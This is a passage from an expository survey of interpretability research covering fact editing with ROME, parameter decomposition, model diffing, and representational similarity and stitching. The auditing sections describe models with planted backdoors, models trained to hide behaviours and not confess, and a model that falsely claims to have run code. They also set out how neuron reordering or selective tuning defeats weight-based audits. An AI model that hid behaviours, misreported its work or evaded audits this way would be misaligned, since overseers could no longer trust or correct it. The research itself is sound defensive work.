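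Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

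### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by trying to change a fact in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), adds a matrix of rank one, meaning a column vector multiplied by a row vector, to W in a single layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, for example, it first finds a key k\* for the subject by averaging the hidden neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" over texts with different random openings. It then searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

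Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of keys k from ordinary text, and it reduces the change along directions that other facts use.

For example, a matrix can store the locations of the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the key for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate of the output stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) maps the Space Needle's key to (1, 0), which is Seattle, and the Eiffel Tower's key to (0, 1), which is Paris.

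To move the Space Needle to Paris, v\* must be (0, 1), so v\* − Wk\* = (−1, 1). With C computed from the two keys, C⁻¹k\* = (1, −0.75), and the denominator of Λ is 1. The edit therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0.75) and (1, −0.75), so Ŵ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0.5). The Space Needle's output is now (0, 1), and the Eiffel Tower's is still (0, 1). Without C, the edit would have added rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the Eiffel Tower's output would have moved to (−0.6, 1.6). A real layer stores far more facts than its keys have dimensions, so ROME can reduce this interference but not remove it.

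On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing. However, *ALOE* (2026) reports documented cases of current editors disturbing other facts about the same subject, damaging knowledge outside the intended scope, and failing to update the consequences of the new fact. Edits are also detectable, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how ROME's rank-one change can help identify the edited layer and the kind of relation edited.

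### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

As the first section described, Hase and colleagues found that edits do not work best at the layer where tracing locates a fact. They should if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. At layer 6 of GPT-J, ROME's default, edits even worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

The experiment with ROME may have left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible change at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so most of the variation in success probably came from the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain,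 but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with the same noise on the subject.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where information passes during a run, which need not be the only place where someone can intervene. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) similarly concludes that the model transforms its representation of a subject several times before it can give an answer, and that an edit can work by interfering with a necessary step, wherever the knowledge is.

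Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful intervention can be misleading evidence of where a model encodes a behavior. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made the model more truthful by adding vectors to their outputs. The same procedure did much less at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for any given set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. Of the 24 heads they tested individually, five were each enough alone, and none of the five had scored well with probes.

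Tracing also gives inconsistent results for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) still used tracing to choose which layers to edit. It traced the formulas for rules to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J and examples of the same rules to layers 13 to 15, and edited the two groups of layers separately.

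Tracing's general findings about where models store facts have held up better than its results for individual facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name, and edits worked best in roughly the same layers. The match was not exact, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

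Other ways of locating facts may be more useful. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that tracing based on a model's output often gives edits no better than updating the whole model. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they instead looked for the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rises quickly, and fine-tuned only those. These edits held up better when the researchers asked the question in a multiple-choice format and when they tried to retrain the model on the old facts. A plausible reason is that output-based tracing favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer, and changing those still lets the model retrieve the fact in another way.

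### Splitting the weights into parts

Editing experiments take layers and heads as given, but a model may spread one operation over several of them or use one for several operations. Parameter decomposition tries to find better units by splitting the weights into parts that each do one job. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

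W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … .

The vector V_c determines what part c responds to, and U_c determines what the part adds to the output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many such sums give the same W. To choose between them, VPD trains a second network to estimate how important each part is for each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. If a part has g = 0, removing it should not affect the model's output. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1 and compares the output with the original model's. Five terms make up the training objective:

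- The output must stay the same when VPD chooses the values of m at random.
- It must also stay the same when an optimiser chooses them to do as much damage as possible.
- As few parts as possible should be important for any one token.
- Parts that are important for many tokens incur an extra penalty, which encourages VPD to break them up.
- The parts must add up to nearly the original weights.

The second term accounts for parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unimportant under a simpler test. But removing only one changes the output by 5, and the optimiser will find this.

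*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a predecessor that used only random values of m, recovered the correct parts in every test on small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to apply the approach to a full language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 per token. Many have roles that people can describe. In one attention layer, for example, two parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Parts in the attention layers usually span several heads, which suggests that heads are often the wrong unit. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions.

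The model was run with different sets of the parts to test whether they account for its behaviour. For each set, the last column of the table gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each part scaled by a random amount between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
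| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts that VPD marks as important for a token perform only as well as a much weaker model. They also fail when an optimiser has enough steps to choose harmful values of m. The output's divergence from the original model's was 0.83 with 20 steps and 25 with 160, so the parts VPD marked as unimportant can still badly distort the output in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. VPD needed fewer parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives.

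Size is a further obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model some 30 times larger. They then gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own method ties each part to a feature of the model's activations and checks the reconstruction at the matrix itself instead of at the model's final output. It scored 62% on the same test, and they also applied it to a matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters. However, these experiments decompose one matrix at a time, so nobody has yet split a whole large model into parts that people can read.

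### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor often has a narrower question, such as whether fine-tuning gave a model a hidden behaviour. If the base model is available, subtracting its weights removes everything that the two models share:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base.

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base weights and leaves nearly all the coordinates in place. Subtracting the weights of a separately trained model would compare unrelated numbers. The difference may also be much simpler than the weights themselves. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries, but if fine-tuning made a rank-one change, two vectors of 4,096 numbers each describe that change completely.

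Zhong and Raghunathan measured how much access to the base model helps detect backdoors. Their method finds the main directions of ΔW, the difference between the tuned and base weights, and flags inputs that produce unusual activations along them. On five models with backdoors, it caught every triggered prompt. When they applied the same analysis to the tuned weights without subtracting the base, it still caught every triggered prompt in two of the models. In the other three, it flagged only 7% to 45% of triggered responses, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary inputs. They suspect that the random initial weights obscure the signal.

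*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

and keeps only the first term, in order to isolate the behaviour that fine-tuning implanted. The test set was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that developers deliberately gave one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. The method clearly outperformed earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents. On models that had learned it from example conversations, it was hardly better than the baseline. A behaviour therefore need not lie along the largest direction of change. The paper's second method needs no weights. It amplifies the differences between the tuned model's token scores and those of a reference model, and performed about as well. The reference can even be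 a model with a safety prompt, which helps when the base model is not available.

Instead of comparing weights, an auditor can run the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts and average the difference in their activations, h_tuned − h_base. As the first section described, this works well for narrow fine-tuning but much less well after broader training. Auditors can also use crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once, to look for differences in individual features.

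*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares the two approaches on models with backdoors and finds that a developer can easily defeat the weight-based methods it tests. One way is to reorder and rescale the hidden neurons, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but means the subtraction no longer compares matching neurons. Another is to fine-tune only the matrices that read from the residual stream, since these methods examine only the matrices that write to it. Neither trick affected the activation-based methods. An auditor could probably undo the reordering by matching the neurons to the base model's before subtracting, but only if they suspected it.

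*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its own fine-tuning changed. In the main test, each model had been fine-tuned to bring up a certain subject only after a secret trigger phrase. With the adapter, it had to name that subject without seeing the trigger. The adapter was trained only on rank-one weight changes but also worked on larger ones, including changes to all the weights. As with an activation oracle, an auditor would have to check the model's answers by other means.

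### Training a model to see what it learns quickly

A model that already has a hidden tendency may need only a small push to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this into a test that requires neither the base model nor the trigger. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them for 100 steps, while allowing only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in new answers, and the result is

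R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the weights.

A high R means that the model learned the behaviour almost as well with few weights as with all of them. Fractions between 3% and 25% of the weights usually worked best, because a model learns nothing with too few weights and any model learns the behaviour with too many.

In the first experiment, five models had each learned a behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when they were told in the prompt that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from control models without the behaviour, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose those seven because their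 behaviour was relatively clear.

It also worked on tendencies that nobody had planted. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0 for each of the other two tendencies.

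To judge whether an R is high, an auditor must compare it with values for other models or other behaviours, so these controls take the place of the base model. The auditor must also think of the behaviour first to supply examples of it, and the test does not reveal what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the test misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that is not there.

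## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representations

The rotated network in the first section behaved exactly like the original but had different activations. That example leaves open how different the activations of two equivalent networks can be. If they can differ only by a rotation and stretching, one matrix can translate one network's activations into the other's. If they can differ in arbitrary ways, researchers have to study every network from scratch. Mathematicians have proofs for some cases. Researchers have made many measurements of real networks but disagree about what they mean.

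### What identical outputs guarantee

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that identical outputs do guarantee closely related activations in the last layer of a typical language model. Their proof covers models that compute the probability of token y after text x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the last activation before the output, g(y) is the vector that the final matrix holds for token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a second model, with f\* and g\*, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text. Take any two tokens a and b and divide their probabilities. The sum cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

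(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g\*(a) − g\*(b)) · f\*(x).

Every pair of tokens gives one equation of this kind. If activations have M entries, M pairs give a system Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x), where the columns of L and L\* are the differences between token vectors. If both matrices are invertible, then

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ f\*(x),

and the same matrix works for every text. The two models' activations are therefore equal up to a linear map. Invertibility requires at least M + 1 possible outputs with sufficiently varied vectors. Language models easily meet this condition, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and activations with at most a few thousand entries.

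The proof applies only to the last layer, whereas most probes and dictionaries use earlier ones. It also assumes that the two models have equally long activations and exactly equal outputs. Roeder and colleagues therefore also used about 2,000 sentences to test four published sizes of GPT-2, which meet neither condition. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of two models' activations that correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if a linear map relates the activations perfectly. Correlations between the models were much higher in the last layer than in three earlier ones, which is consistent with the theory.

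Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs give no such guarantee. They measured the difference between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the models assign. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.998, "dog" 0.00199 and "ship" 0.00001, and another swaps the numbers for "dog" and "ship". The KL divergence is only about 0.01, because both models nearly always answer "cat". But Roeder's equations use the logarithms of probability ratios, and the log ratio of "dog" to "ship" is 5.3 in one model and −5.3 in the other, so the equations no longer establish a relation between the two sets of activations.

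Nielsen and colleagues built a general counterexample in which two models have nearly the same output probabilities but dissimilar representations. In the first model, they placed each cluster of inputs near the output vector for its label. They made the second by moving the clusters, together with their output vectors, to different places. Both models give the same label the highest probability for every input, but they rank the other labels differently. Lengthening the output vectors makes those other labels less likely without changing the activations. In a simulation, this reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001 or below.

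Two image classifiers trained on the same data also arranged their classes differently. In one, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the average canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, their outputs were not close, with a KL divergence above 1.1. The networks also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which leaves unusually little room to keep related classes together.

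Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance between models' outputs, which compares log-probabilities and so takes unlikely outputs into account. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation. With 4,096 entries, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/8,192, so it offers little practical assurance about large models. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had both outputs closer to each other's and more similar representations.

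Other theoretical work considers the world model that a network might contain. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, systems whose hidden states change in response to actions and produce observations. Two unrestricted transducers that behave identically can have structures that do not map onto a common simpler one, even approximately. But if the transducers are linear and as small as possible, small differences in behaviour lead to only small differences in structure. A similar result holds, under some further conditions, for transducers whose next state is determined by the current state, the action and the observation. These results support convergence only if networks contain such minimal transducers. Experiments have found partial evidence that neural networks contain the second kind, but Cifuentes knows of none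 that has found the linear kind.

### Two measures of similarity

Since theory settles so little about real networks, researchers run two networks on the same n inputs and compare how each arranges them. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

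CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the same as computing the dot product between every pair of inputs in each network and taking the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables. A value of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Mutual nearest neighbours, the other common measure, uses only the k inputs closest to each input i. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are these sets in the two networks, the score is

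S = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are and how each network arranges more distant inputs.

CKA is unaffected by rotations and uniform changes of scale, but changes when a representation is stretched along one direction. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that is unaffected by all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also found that the directions along which activations vary most are similar in networks trained from different starting points, so the amount of variation along a direction carries information.

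The choice matters because Roeder's theorem allows any invertible linear map. Suppose a network represents four sentences as (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so that each sentence's nearest neighbour is the one directly above or below it. In a second network, the first coordinate is the same but the second is three times as large. The vertical distances increase from 2 to 6 while the horizontal ones stay at 4, so every sentence has a new nearest neighbour. With k = 1, the neighbour score is 0, and CKA is 0.62. The next layer can undo the stretching exactly, so the two networks can still have identical outputs. Tripling the first coordinate instead changes no nearest neighbours, so the neighbour score is 1, and CKA is 0.98.

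### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world that produces them corresponds to the real objects.

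"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks arranged images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. In a second experiment, vision models were given pictures from Wikipedia and language models were given the captions, to test whether a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with the vision models. Those that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. More detailed captions increased the agreement.

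Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why separately trained networks might learn similar representations. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

They support the hypothesis with a proof for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some training methods teach a network to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the dot product of two observations' representations becomes

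f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the observations occur together. The logarithm is positive for things that occur together more often than chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and each of these belongs to only one event, then two captions occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same dot products. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues compared colours that occur together in images with colour words that occur together in text. Both gave arrangements of colours that resembled human perception.

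Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1. This is well above the score of about 0.01 expected from unrelated models with ten neighbours and about a thousand inputs, but it means that, on average, the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours.

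Philosophers have questioned what the models are supposed to be converging towards. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, isn't a representation. The dot products in the proof are a definite candidate, but only for the idealised world. Landau and Keren distinguish the modest claim that models learn similar statistics because their data have a similar structure from the stronger claim that they are recovering the structure of reality. The evidence cannot establish the stronger claim, because measures such as CKA compare patterns of similarity and do not show what any internal state represents.

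### Agreement after correcting for chance

Two unrelated networks can have a high CKA. With about a thousand inputs and thousands of coordinates per activation, many coordinates correlate by chance, and these correlations do not cancel because CKA adds up squared values. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of inputs. Larger models have wider layers, so their scores can rise without any more real agreement. The neighbour measure is far less affected, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any network width.

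Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. If one model has 32 layers and the other has 24, the reported score is the highest of 768 and can be high by chance.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and find the best score over all pairs of layers again. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance can produce. If c is the value that only 5% of them exceed, the corrected score is

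max[(observed score − c) / (1 − c), 0].

For example, if the raw score is 0.6 and c is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the measure Huh and colleagues had used in their main experiments, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the models agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one.

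In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore constructed a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. If T_X and T_Y are the trees of two models, the score is

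|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

The same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction, all shared more links than chance would explain. Agreement generally rose with model size, as it did for neighbours.

They then added distances to both measures. Each neighbour or link that two models share counts for

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical distance in that model. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table gives the share of the original agreement that remained, along with the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other.

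| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one model | Local agreement left | Global agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The formula itself causes part of this fall, since at τ = 0.01 even a 10% difference counts as almost complete disagreement. Stronger evidence is that larger models lost much of their advantage over smaller ones as τ fell, so the growing agreement about which inputs belong together does not extend to exact distances. The first row suggests that the distances are still fairly similar. At τ = 1, a link's weight is the shorter length divided by the longer one, so lengths probably differed by about 15% on average. This may be only weak evidence of agreement, because distances between vectors with thousands of entries often vary little.

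### Similar activations and different answers

All these tests compare models of images or video with models of text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compares language models with each other, on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of its results come from 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Usama and Chang's most surprising result is that untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained models were, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They did not correct for chance, and 800 inputs are few for activations this wide, so the CKA scores may be inflated. But the neighbour measure, whose chance level here is below 0.01, gave the same order (0.592 for untrained models, 0.435 for trained ones). As with the probes and sparse autoencoders in earlier sections, the likely explanation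 is that random weights keep different words distinct, so two untrained transformers can arrange the same problems in similar ways.

Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models' representations less similar. However, this result depends on which layers are averaged, because the trained models' middle layers reached a CKA of 0.944, higher than the untrained models' average.

They also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that language models encode a problem in similar ways but compute the answer differently. The size of the drop is uncertain because they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

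The models' representations were more similar, as measured by CKA, on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). CKA was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). On hard problems, the models' attention was spread over more of the text, which may blur the differences between them. In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must do it similarly. They admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

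Usama and Chang's last experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly did so for another model with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%, so very little transferred. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, but this was measured on just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On a larger set of 224 problems, 5.5% of answers changed.

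The researchers call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has almost no effect on the output. The experiment supports this only for information about whether a model will answer correctly. A model does not need that information to answer, so deleting it would not be expected to change much. Information that models share about the subject of a problem could still greatly affect their answers.

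### Where the findings conflict

Gröger and colleagues disagree with You and colleagues mostly about the meaning of "local". Both groups used the same pictures and captions, and both found that models agree on which inputs belong together and much less on exact distances. The spanning tree is also partly a local measure. If no two distances are equal, the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each of these links can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, so they make up at least half of the tree. This may be why scores for the tree and for neighbours had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Counting only the remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, would be a better test of agreement at a larger scale.

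Researchers also disagree about why networks are alike. Huh and colleagues attribute the similarity to what capable models learn about the world, while Usama and Chang attribute much of it to the architecture and the input. Shuffling cannot decide between these explanations because it corrects only for accidental agreement. Two untrained networks agree because they process the same text. Shuffling one network's inputs destroys that agreement, so it is absent from the shuffled baseline and remains in the corrected score. Comparisons between vision and language models are less affected by this problem, because a picture and its caption share no pixels or words that random weights could preserve. A convincing test for two language models would need both corrected scores and untrained networks for comparison.

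The measurements of late layers also seem to conflict. Roeder and colleagues found that the last layer was the most similar across GPT-2 models, whereas Usama and Chang found that similarity collapses late in the network. But Roeder and colleagues used CCA, which ignores stretching, while Usama and Chang used CKA, which is sensitive to it. The four GPT-2 models also share a vocabulary and a developer, while Usama and Chang compared models from eight families with different vocabularies. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

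How similar two models appear depends at least as much on why they differ as on the measure used. As the first section described, McCann's models differed only in their random starting point, and a fitted rotation was enough to transfer a sparse autoencoder between them. A rotation preserves every distance, so distances as well as neighbours must have been very similar in those models. The weak similarity in distances between vision and language models is therefore a poor guide to how much two language models trained in the same way have in common.

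## Translating one model's activations into another's

Converting one model's activations into another's requires a map, a function that takes a source model's activation and estimates what a target model would compute for the same input. A similarity score can't do this because it only summarises how closely the two models' activations correspond. Most maps are linear with an offset. Methods for building them differ mainly in the data they require: paired activations, labels for a task, a few shared reference inputs, or only a large collection of vectors from each model.

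### Fitting a map

Researchers run both models on the same inputs and save one activation from each. If xᵢ is the source's activation for input i and yᵢ is the target's, they look for the matrix W and offset b that minimise

Σ‖xᵢW + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

As in a probe's training, the term with λ penalises large entries in W, which matters most for directions along which the source's activations hardly vary. Let X and Y be tables with one activation per row and the column averages x̄ and ȳ subtracted. The solution is

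W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, b = ȳ − x̄W,

where I is the identity matrix.

For example, models A and B from the first section differ only by a rotation. Suppose four sentences have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in A, and (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in B. The averages are zero, so b is zero. XᵀX has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and XᵀY has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). With λ = 0, W therefore has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the rotation that could not be determined from inputs and outputs alone. It turns A's activation (0.9, −0.4) for a new sentence into (0.4, 0.9), which matches B's activation. With λ = 0.1, the result shrinks by about 5%, to (0.38, 0.86).

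If the sample had contained only the first two sentences, which do not differ in formality, any positive λ would have made the second row of W zero, and the map would have discarded formality. Real maps have similar limits. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) reports that linear maps between two Gemma models worked on the inputs and task used to fit them but failed on others.

Language models pose a further problem because two models may split the same text into different tokens. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) pair each token from one model with the first token from the other that ends at the same character or later. If one model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and the other keeps it whole, both pieces pair with the whole word.

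### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Stitching tests a map by passing an input through the early layers of one network, converting their output with the map, and feeding the result to the later layers of another network. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried this with AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43%. When they replaced its early layers with those of another network and used no map, the error rose above 99%. With a trained map after the first layer, it returned to 43%, even when the replacement layer came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects. With the map after the fifth layer, the error was 50% when the replacement layers came from a network trained on the same kind of images as AlexNet, and 65% when they came from the one trained on places.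 This suggests that early layers are more general than later ones.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a measure of similarity. They freeze both networks, train only a simple map s on the task, and compute

stitching penalty = lowest loss of the stitched network over all s − loss of the network that supplies the back.

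If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3 points means the swap lowers accuracy by 3 points, which is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. A powerful map could learn the task by itself and hide any mismatch. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in front sections with random weights and found a high penalty, especially when they stitched at later layers.

Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% more error. When one network was trained with labels and the other without, the increase was at most 5%. In one such pair, CKA, a measure of similarity, varied from 0.35 to 0.9 between layers, yet stitching never added more than 3% error, so a good stitch does not require a high CKA. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric measure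 such as CKA cannot. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from a measure related to CKA, which implies that high similarity favours a good stitch.

They took low penalties as evidence that the networks had learned essentially equivalent representations, but *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that this does not follow. Smith and colleagues trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to read greyscale handwritten digits. They then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network and trained the map so that each of the ten colours produced a different digit. The stitched network was right 100% of the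 time, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Random noise arranged in ten clusters also worked. The map only has to move each cluster to a region that the back of the digit network classifies as the required digit, whatever the clusters represent.

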